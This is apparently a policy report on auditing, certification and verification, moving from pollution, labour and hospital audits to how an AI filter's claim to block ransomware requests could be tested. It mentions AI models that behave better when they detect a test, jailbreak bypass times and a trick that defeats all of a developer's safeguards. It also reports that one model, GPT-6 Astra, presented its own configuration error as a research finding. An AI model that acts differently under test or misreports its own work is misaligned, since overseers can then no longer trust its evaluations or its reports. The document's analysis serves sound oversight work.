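The evidence on two parts of the package is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. That is consistent with the bonus having an effect, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed. They also found tentative signs that auditors who had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant became more accurate at such plants.

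The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have had to skip it. So if Illinois only moved Brackwell's audit fee into a central fund, it couldn't cite Gujarat as evidence that the change would work.

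### Who the auditors are

Factors other than money also affect what auditors record. Global brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions, and these audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard prohibiting such hazards.

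Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits by one large auditing firm, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same supplier at different times, adjusting for the year and the supplier's number of previous audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
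|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited this supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |

Teams with a longer-serving member also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Neither postgraduate degrees nor, more surprisingly, unannounced visits made a clear difference.

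Nobody repeated these audits, so Short and colleagues can't say which teams were right. A team that records more violations may be more perceptive or just more pedantic. Suppliers who paid for an audit may also have differed that year in some way the study didn't capture. The auditing firm said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that certain teams got the worse factories.

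Audits paid for by the supplier recorded about 8% fewer violations. This modest difference is the closest thing here to a separate estimate of the effect of who pays. It can't be compared directly with the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, because the two studies measure different things, but it is consistent with the view that changing the payer explains only part of that fall. The buyer isn't a neutral payer either, since it may prefer not to learn about violations such as locked fire exits at a cheap supplier.

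### Comparing the remedies

Illinois and California have mostly chosen the remedies that change the relationship between auditor and client least. The Illinois column below is based on the audit provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's text. The California column combines SB 813, on designated expert auditors, with CalMatters' copy of the official digest of AB 1405, on auditor registration.

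| Remedy | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees tied to results | Yes | Probably, under a general rule against interests that would impair independence |
| Cooling-off period between working for a company and auditing it | None | None of fixed length. Auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit |
| Rotation of auditors | None | None listed |
| Auditor assigned by an outside body | No, the developer hires the auditor | No |
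| Pooled funding | No, the developer pays | No |
| Accreditation | No, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence | Optional state designation for experts, and compulsory registration for covered audits |
| An "auditor of auditors" | None | In part. A state agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry |

A ban on fees tied to results stops the crudest kind of bribe and is very easy to enforce, but it doesn't affect the accounting firm's $2 million of future profit. Illinois's Act doesn't expressly prevent an auditor from selling its client advice, though a court could perhaps read the Act's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer to cover a large consulting contract. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter and bars certifiers of AI management systems from selling their clients advice on AI management.

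**Cooling-off periods.** An auditor who hopes to work for Brackwell has a reason to go easy on the company. An earlier version of AB 1405, preserved in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. It would also have barred audits of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced both rules with the ban on job-seeking during the audit and the general rule on interests. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at Brackwell within days of signing the report.

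**Rotation.** The evidence for making companies change audit firms is thin. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and more than a quarter of its readings were still falsely reported as compliant. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies rotate their auditors, and Congress declined. But Short and colleagues found their effect for individuals who returned, within a single firm. Brackwell's auditor could therefore change some of its team each year, and the firm would keep what it had learned about Brackwell's systems.

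Assigning auditors goes further, because it stops the client from shopping for a lenient one. It is also rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues didn't know of any other market where the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly. They suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would in frontier AI. Illinois could draw an auditor for Brackwell from a list of qualified firms, keep it in place for three years, and pay it from a levy on all large developers. California's designated experts might eventually supply such a list.

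**Accreditation** mainly addresses competence. Gujarat certified its auditors and checked their degrees, but nobody routinely checked their readings until the experiment. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and specialties, and say it needs ways to hold auditors accountable.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes auditing standards, subject to final government approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's agency has some of these powers, but it investigates alleged violations, so somebody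 usually has to suspect an auditor first.

An oversight body would learn most by redoing some of the work. If an inspector had only read the files in Gujarat, many of the invented readings would have looked perfectly plausible. Repeating a test on a fixed version of an AI model should be easier than repeating a pollution reading, since the smoke from a chimney changes by the hour. Suppose a second team reruns each of Brackwell's safety tests with a probability of 20%, and an auditor has invented five results. The chance that the second team reruns at least one of them is

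1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If an auditor invents ten results, the chance that a second team catches at least one is 89%. An auditor that could lose its accreditation over one invented result would be taking a serious risk. But the second team can run the tests only if Brackwell gives it access too.

### Independence and expertise

All these remedies depend on having enough auditors to choose from. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". That is only a slight exaggeration, because few people can both audit a company and test a frontier model, and many of those who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

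Rules on independence shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in frontier developers, and that former employees often can't easily sell theirs because the companies are private. Other professions also worry when an auditor gets too much of its yearly fees from one client, commonly more than 10% or 15%. A firm that did only frontier audits would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, even if all paid the same, and there may not be that many. If there aren't, the firm would have to find other work or be allowed a higher limit.

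A strict rule can therefore produce an honest auditor who doesn't notice anything. The chance that the public learns about a fault is roughly

chance that the auditor recognises it × chance that the auditor reports it.

Suppose one of Brackwell's biology tests is badly designed. An independent generalist has a 30% chance of recognising the flaw and a 95% chance of then reporting it, so the overall chance of a report is about 29%. A former Brackwell engineer who still owns shares has a 90% chance of recognising the flaw but only a 50% chance of then reporting it, which makes the overall chance 45%. On these invented figures, the conflicted expert is more useful. If the engineer's chance of reporting a recognised flaw fell to 30%, the generalist would be slightly more useful.

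It may be possible to combine them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company, while others on the team may do so if they disclose it. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. If the engineer tells an independent lead auditor about 70% of the faults he recognises, and the lead reports 95% of those, the chance rises to

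0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 60%.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor who doesn't understand the engineer's work could become a figurehead. They also cite research showing that financial audit results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Illinois requires such a signature.

Having only a few auditors may help, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility, but cite recent American history as evidence that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

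Deep access can also weaken independence. An evaluator who works inside a developer sees far more than an outsider, but may come to depend on the company's goodwill and share its outlook. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, lists embedding outsiders in AI companies among current proposals and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. METR's new employee-like access at Anthropic will be an early test of whether close observers remain willing to criticise.

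While experts are scarce, it makes more sense to relax the rules on past employment than the rules on reporting. Readers can take a disclosed conflict of interest into account, but not a finding that the company removed without telling them. Illinois gets this partly wrong because, although it requires auditors to disclose their conflicts, it lets the developer decide what to redact from the published report. A second auditor with access to the full text could at least check whether the redactions conceal a serious fault.

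## Whether certified organisations perform better

Even an honest, expert auditor reports only whether a company meets the criteria. To find out whether certified companies also get better results, someone has to measure their results against those of uncertified companies.

It is not yet known whether organisations with AI certification perform better. ISO/IEC 42001 is only about three years old, so few companies have held a certificate long enough for anyone to compare several years of results. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of AI audits. Buyers could use these to identify careful auditors, but the assessments would not measure whether certified companies get better results.

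Researchers have studied older certification programs by comparing deaths, pollution and business failures at certified hospitals, factories and other businesses with those at uncertified ones. The findings are mixed, and they are hard to interpret because most of these organisations chose whether to apply.

### Who applies for a certificate

Suppose 200 companies each sell one hiring tool, and half of the companies are well run. Of the tools from well-run companies, 90% perform acceptably, compared with 50% of the others. Certification is voluntary and doesn't affect how any tool performs. Well-run companies already keep good records, so 80 of them apply, compared with 20 of the badly run ones. Every company that applies gets a certificate.

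| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Tools that perform acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 20 | 72 + 10 = 82 out of 100 |
| Uncertified | 20 | 80 | 18 + 40 = 58 out of 100 |

Certified companies do better by 24 percentage points, although the certificate had no effect. The gap is a *selection effect*, because the companies that apply already differ from the rest before being audited.

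A buyer can still use the certificate, since a certified tool has an 82% chance of performing acceptably, whatever the reason. But if a legislator made certification compulsory because of these figures, all 200 companies would have certificates and still only 140 of the tools (70%) would perform acceptably. Buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell companies apart.

A raw comparison can also make certification look less effective than it is, if poor performers are more likely to seek it. In an early version of their study of American manufacturers, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, the economists Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest that heavily polluting plants might get an environmental certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections.

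Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing each certified company with a similar uncertified one, or by following the same companies before and after certification. They can also look for an *instrument*, meaning something that makes certification more likely but doesn't affect performance in any other way. Each method relies on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

### Quality and environmental management

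ISO 9001, a standard for quality management systems, is a useful comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because both concern how a company organises its work. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to study what happened to employers and their staff after the employer adopted ISO 9001.

Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than the matched companies that didn't. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at those that had adopted it.

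Matching makes two groups alike in characteristics researchers can observe. It can't rule out that managers who expect their company to do well are more willing to pay for a certificate, or that a large new customer demanded one and also brought in the extra sales. The outcomes are also only loosely related to product quality. A hospital group would be glad to know that Pellworth will still exist in five years, but Pellworth could prosper while ranking nurses badly.

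Research on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, comes closer to measuring what the standard is meant to improve. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) describe the program's monitoring and sanctions as weak, which might let a company take the certificate and neglect the work. They studied over 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, and the difference remained after Potoski and Prakash accounted for the facilities' earlier records. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, they also found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

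This is fairly good evidence that a management standard can improve outcomes even when it is weakly enforced. An experiment would be stronger evidence, because a company that had already decided to replace a dirty furnace might have applied for a certificate in the same year.

Later work found a narrower effect. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from American factories that make transportation equipment. They used an instrumental variable to deal with selection, and let the effect of certification differ between lightly and heavily polluting plants. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that small firms and off-site pollution might need other incentives or regulations.

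A researcher who looked only at on-site pollution at large firms would therefore have judged ISO 14001 too favorably. The early version of the study also lists four papers in which other researchers found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Potoski and Prakash acknowledged that the debate was continuing. The standard's effect probably depends on the company and on which result researchers measure, so a buyer couldn't learn much about a particular certificate from a single average.

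### Hospital accreditation and patient deaths

An American hospital needs an outside review to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. It can pay a private organisation to accredit it or have a state agency inspect it. This kind of accreditation is closer to what ISO/IEC calls certification, because the reviewers examine the hospital itself rather than an organisation that checks hospitals.

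*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. It used records of more than 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The comparison adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses, and between hospitals, such as size and location.

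| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, while patients liked the state-reviewed hospitals slightly better. The difference in deaths among patients with medical conditions is harder to interpret. Lam and colleagues tested four main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance, so they lowered the threshold for significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.0125 (0.05 ÷ 4). The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which did not meet the stricter threshold. They concluded that accreditation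 is not associated with lower mortality.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The estimate is four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to eight. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile if real. The study rules out a large difference in deaths between the two groups, unless an unmeasured factor hides it.

The two groups of hospitals were very different. About 93% of those reviewed by the states had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more resources to choose accreditation, which would make it look better than it is, but they still found little benefit. However, if large hospitals also treat sicker patients than the insurance records show, the comparison could make accreditation look worse than it is.

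The study compares privately accredited hospitals with hospitals inspected by the state, and Lam and colleagues describe the state inspections as yearly and unannounced. Because both groups had outside inspections, the study doesn't show how hospitals would perform without any. It is better evidence on whether a hospital should pay for private accreditation. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which dominates the market, also did about as well as those accredited by its competitors, with no consistent difference between them.

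Lam and colleagues think accreditation may have little effect on outcomes because reviewers concentrate on a hospital's structure and procedures. This explanation fits an earlier study, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), which examined how often hospitals follow recommended steps in care. Lam and colleagues summarise it as finding that accredited hospitals did marginally better on these steps. Several of the 2011 study's researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which has an interest in the result.

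Other studies are more favorable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, includes 24 studies of clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five found none, and none was negative overall. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a Korean study, found that 30-day mortality among heart attack and stroke patients was lower after hospitals gained accreditation than before. Staffing and the kind of patients treated did not change significantly. However, treatment may have improved over the same years for other reasons.

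The surgeon Pellegrini (2019) criticised Lam and colleagues and argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 articles with statistical analysis, of which 135 (79%) had positive findings and four had negative ones. In such a count, a small improvement in paperwork carries the same weight as a large fall in deaths, and studies that find no effect may be less likely to be published. Pellegrini's point about outcomes is fair, because nobody should expect a rule about storing medicines to reduce every kind of death. But patients who see an accreditation seal may well take it to mean that they are more likely to survive.

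*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided selection bias by comparing patients within the same hospitals. It covered 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, and compared patients admitted during the inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Mortality was lower during inspections and, according to Lam and colleagues, returned to its usual level afterwards.

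Each hospital was compared with itself and didn't choose the inspection date, so better-run hospitals seeking accreditation can't explain the difference. Staff seem to have worked more carefully while they were being watched. This is encouraging about inspection, since it shows that the hospitals could do better, but less encouraging about the certificate, since the hospitals also held it in the other weeks.

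### The PIP breast implants

Average outcomes are a poor guide to rare disasters, which are often what people most want certification to prevent. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. European medical device law required it to appoint a notified body before selling them, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system.

In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone in its breast implants. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) describes it as a low-grade substitute for medical silicone. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

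One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the substitution if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its own obligations. Those obligations included making sure that the manufacturer followed its approved quality system.

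The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices. It left national law to determine when a notified body that neglects its duties must compensate them, but national courts couldn't treat such claims less favorably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. The judges returned the question of liability to the national courts, as the lawyers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. DW therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found TÜV Rheinland not responsible.

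French courts were later tougher on TÜV Rheinland than the 2017 headlines suggested. In 2018, the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a decision that had cleared the company. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

PIP broke the rules that the notified body was there to enforce when it filled its implants with unapproved silicone. But in an ordinary year, an auditor did not have to examine the evidence that would have exposed PIP most directly, such as its invoices or the contents of an implant. An auditor could therefore do everything on the standard list and miss the fraud. Whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault depended on whether it had come across signs that should have made it look further.

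### The Ali Enterprises fire

The 2012 factory fire in Pakistan mentioned earlier killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, on 11 September. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate to SA8000, Social Accountability International's (SAI) standard for decent working conditions. The standard covers health and safety, including fire precautions.

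*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, summarises the findings of a Pakistani federal report. The factory had no fire alarms, bars covered the windows, and two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

SAI wrote the standard, and a related body called SAAS accredited the certifiers, including RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate on 20 August. A subcontractor, RI&CA, had audited the factory in June and July. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, the accredited company, RINA, never visited the factory, and SAAS had not accredited RI&CA.

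RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when the auditors visited, and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire two months later. This explanation is more plausible for some hazards than for others.

| What went wrong | Was it within SA8000's scope? | Could it have changed after the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked exits | Yes | Easily, within minutes |
| No fire alarms | Yes | Possibly, if someone removed them |
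| Wooden mezzanine | Yes, as a fire hazard | Only if someone built it that summer |
| Too few emergency exits and stairs | Yes | Hardly |
| Someone starting a fire deliberately | No | Not applicable |

The managers may have deceived the auditors. Survivors said they had to lie about their working conditions under threat of dismissal, and a worker whose account the Clean Clothes Campaign published said that fire extinguishers appeared only when auditors came. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, states in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had earlier audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left.

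Managers can stage extinguishers for an audit more easily than they can stage a staircase. In an open letter, the Clean Clothes Campaign wrote that the mezzanine was clearly visible from an entrance. RINA claimed in 2013 that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans, but it has not released the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't check what the auditors recorded. Based on the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that the auditors missed serious violations that the standard covered, and perhaps others that managers hid.

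Two matters do seem to have been out of scope, the first being whether the owners had permission to build the mezzanine. In a notice about a different issue, SAAS (2026) states that SA8000 "is not a legal compliance audit", so an auditor could perhaps leave the building permit to the authorities, but not the danger to workers.

The other is how the fire started. A Karachi court ruled in 2020 that two men had set it because the owners had not paid extortion money (DW, *Pakistan sentences 2 men to death over garment factory fire*, 2020). Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both in June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt (The Express Tribune, *Top court acquits two MQM workers*, 2026). The provincial government objected that the judges had ignored eyewitness, medical and other evidence (Butt, *Sindh govt challenges SC acquittal verdict in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026). In October the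 Supreme Court dismissed the government's request for a review (Express News, *سانحہ بلدیہ ٹاؤن*, 2026).

Alarms and open exits save lives however a fire starts, so the dispute over the cause of this fire doesn't excuse a bad audit, even though labour auditors aren't expected to identify arsonists.

Victims' families and labour groups complained about RINA to Italy's national contact point, a government office that handles complaints under OECD guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation failed when RINA refused to sign the proposed settlement. In its final statement, *Italy* (2020), the contact point made non-binding recommendations that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the families "without any implication in terms of liability" and assess risks more carefully in countries like Pakistan.

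### What carries over to AI

Selection effects almost certainly apply to AI. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and ServiceNow were early recipients of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and all can afford large compliance departments. If their products have fewer faults than those of small start-ups, the certificate will be one of many possible reasons.

The ISO 14001 studies are probably the nearest guide to what an AI management standard might achieve. They suggest it would bring a modest improvement at some companies and none at others. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, because American factories had to obey pollution laws whether or not they held a certificate, and researchers could look up their toxic releases. Pellworth largely chooses its own measure of success, and no public record shows how many good nurses its tool rejects.

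Buyers of AI should also worry that a tool will perform better under inspection, as the hospitals did, though for different reasons. A vendor could give the auditor a slower, more careful configuration than the one customers use, and some AI models behave better when they detect a test. But a customer can test software without warning far more easily than a state can inspect a hospital. The hospital group, for example, could mix a few invented applications into an ordinary batch without Pellworth knowing.

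A software maker could make a substitution similar to PIP's. Suppose Corvane, the maker of the stadium face-recognition system, documents one model and installs a cheaper one. A notified body that read only the documents would miss this, just as it would miss the wrong silicone. But software is easier to check than an implant. The auditor can compute a *hash* of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the model at the stadium. If Corvane runs the model on its own servers, the auditor needs access to those as well.

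The 2017 judgment interpreted an old law on medical devices, so it doesn't settle how much a notified body for AI has to check. The AI Act gives notified bodies more explicit duties, including testing a system themselves if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. An AI notified body that accepted poor tests might therefore find it harder than TÜV Rheinland did to argue that the law hadn't required it to do more.

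The subcontracting in Karachi is also relevant while AI auditors are scarce. If an accounting firm signs the audit of a frontier developer but hires specialists to examine the models, readers need to know who did which part and whether anyone checked that the specialists were competent. The Illinois law helps because it requires the auditor's report to name the people who carried out the audit.

Researchers will find it much harder to study catastrophic risk than deaths in hospitals. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have an audit, so there will be no similar unaudited companies for comparison. The events are also very rare. Suppose there are ten such developers, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that audits halve this risk. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is

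0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% if audits have no effect, and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% if they halve the risk.

Because catastrophes are rare, five years without one would be only weak evidence that the audits worked. Researchers would have to study more common events, such as security failures that developers caught in time, and argue that these predict catastrophes.

Hiring tools are a better subject, because there are many vendors and each tool scores thousands of people. A regulator could randomly choose which vendors have to be certified first, as researchers in Gujarat randomly chose which factories got the new audit rules. It could have the same independent team measure every vendor's tool before and after the first group is certified. The vendors still waiting would be the comparison group that most studies of certification lack.

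## What it takes to verify performance, and where that stops

A regulator certifying hiring tools needs a fair way to measure every tool, and so do buyers who want to know how well a system works instead of inferring it from a certificate. Verification follows much the same order for any system. Someone states the claim, the conditions of use and the threshold, chooses a measure, obtains access, runs the test, estimates how uncertain the result is, and watches for changes after release.

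Suppose Brackwell, the hypothetical frontier developer, says on its website, "Our filter stops people from using our model to write ransomware." Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The filter is a smaller AI model that reads every request and answer and blocks those it classifies as malicious. The hospital group can't treat patients without their records, so it wants to know whether the claim is true.

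### From a slogan to a testable claim

Taken literally, a single success anywhere would refute Brackwell's sentence, and no test could ever confirm it. A tester needs something narrower, such as:

*On the public chat service, with the model and filter released on 1 October, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for ransomware obtain working code.*

"Public chat service" excludes business customers who build Brackwell's model into their own software. "Working code" means that somebody has to run what the model produces on a sealed-off computer, because a long and confident answer may be useless. The choice of "requests" as the unit favors Brackwell. A criminal who tries 500 times needs only one success, and if each try independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one success is

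1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A filter that blocked everything would also satisfy the claim, so the claim needs a second limit. The tester might add that the filter may wrongly block at most 1 in 100 ordinary programming requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define such measures and criteria themselves, instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked.

### What to measure, and with what access

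The share of requests that succeed tells us more about ordinary misuse than about what an expert could do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has measured how long its own experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. However, every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

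A filter could stop 9,999 of 10,000 clumsy requests, and a professional could still get past it in twenty minutes. Professionals probably write most of the ransomware that hospitals need to fear, so the hospital group should ask for both the share of clumsy requests the filter stops and the time a professional needs to get past it.

The tester then needs an account that Brackwell won't close after repeated suspicious requests. Running the model with the filter switched off also helps. If the model can't write working ransomware anyway, a perfect score isn't evidence that the filter works, and the hospital group may discover that it doesn't when Brackwell releases a more capable model.

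Brackwell shouldn't see the test requests, because it could train the filter to recognise them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests. They also suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the one they tested is the one customers are using.

The tester collects 3,000 requests that resemble what criminals send, written in several languages and disguised in various ways, such as by posing as homework exercises. Programmers run any code that comes back. The tester also submits ordinary programming requests to see how many the filter wrongly blocks.

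### What zero failures in 3,000 trials means

Suppose that none of the 3,000 requests obtains working code. As with an auditor's clean sample of complaint records, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

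A good approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, so Brackwell's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 narrowly passes. But if people send the service ten million such requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 responses containing working ransomware. The test can't rule out that many failures, though there may be none.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in ten million uses |
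|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%, so Brackwell would no longer have shown what it claimed. To show it with one failure, Brackwell would need about 4,750 trials. If Brackwell patches the filter against the request that got through, the tester should start again with new requests rather than count the other 2,999 as a clean result, because the patched filter is a different filter.

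The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times, and all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times higher than it would be for 3,000 independent trials.

The bound also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the programmers overlook one working program in five, perhaps because it needs a small repair before it runs, the bound rises to 0.125% and the claim fails.

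The hardest assumption to defend is that the 3,000 requests are representative, because criminals learn from each other. Imagine that the true failure rate in October is 0.05%, and that in November someone posts a trick online that works nine times in ten. If only 2% of requests use the trick, the overall rate becomes

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.8%,

which is 18 times the threshold, although Brackwell hasn't changed anything.

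Running three thousand trials is practical when each is a short request, but much less so for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Doing 3,000 tasks of 27 hours each for a human comparison would take one person about 40 years. Kinniment and colleagues also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

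### Why rare catastrophes resist this method

To show that its model contributes to a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses, Brackwell would need about three billion trials without a failure. At a hundred trials a second, that would take nearly a year, and Brackwell would probably have replaced the model by then.

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let testers fully verify an AI system's performance. They can sample ransomware requests because criminals send them all the time, but nobody knows what a representative sample of the situations that lead to an AI catastrophe would look like. Testers can also see whether a model answers a question about a biological weapon, but they can't let someone build the weapon to see whether the answer helped.

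Developers can instead estimate the parts of a risk and multiply them. Suppose Brackwell has three safeguards: the filter, the model's own refusals, and staff who review suspicious accounts. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. But suppose one trick, such as spreading a request over several accounts, defeats all three once in 10,000 attempts. The risk is about 100,000 times higher than the multiplied estimate. Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal this, and a joint test with 3,000 attempts would have a 74% chance of missing it.

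Showing that the model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards is more convincing, because the safeguards' failure rate then hardly matters. This is another reason for a tester to have a version with the filter off. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and eventually a developer has to rely on its safeguards.

### High scores and useful work

So far, the tester has measured almost exactly what the claim describes. Buyers of AI usually have to rely on less direct evidence, such as a model's score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of that index.

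*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders scored the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two were barely distinguishable on the index. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

An average of 65% is the share of a grading checklist that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks that the model completed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this in its account of an earlier round with older models. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set such a low output limit in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding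 about the models it was testing.

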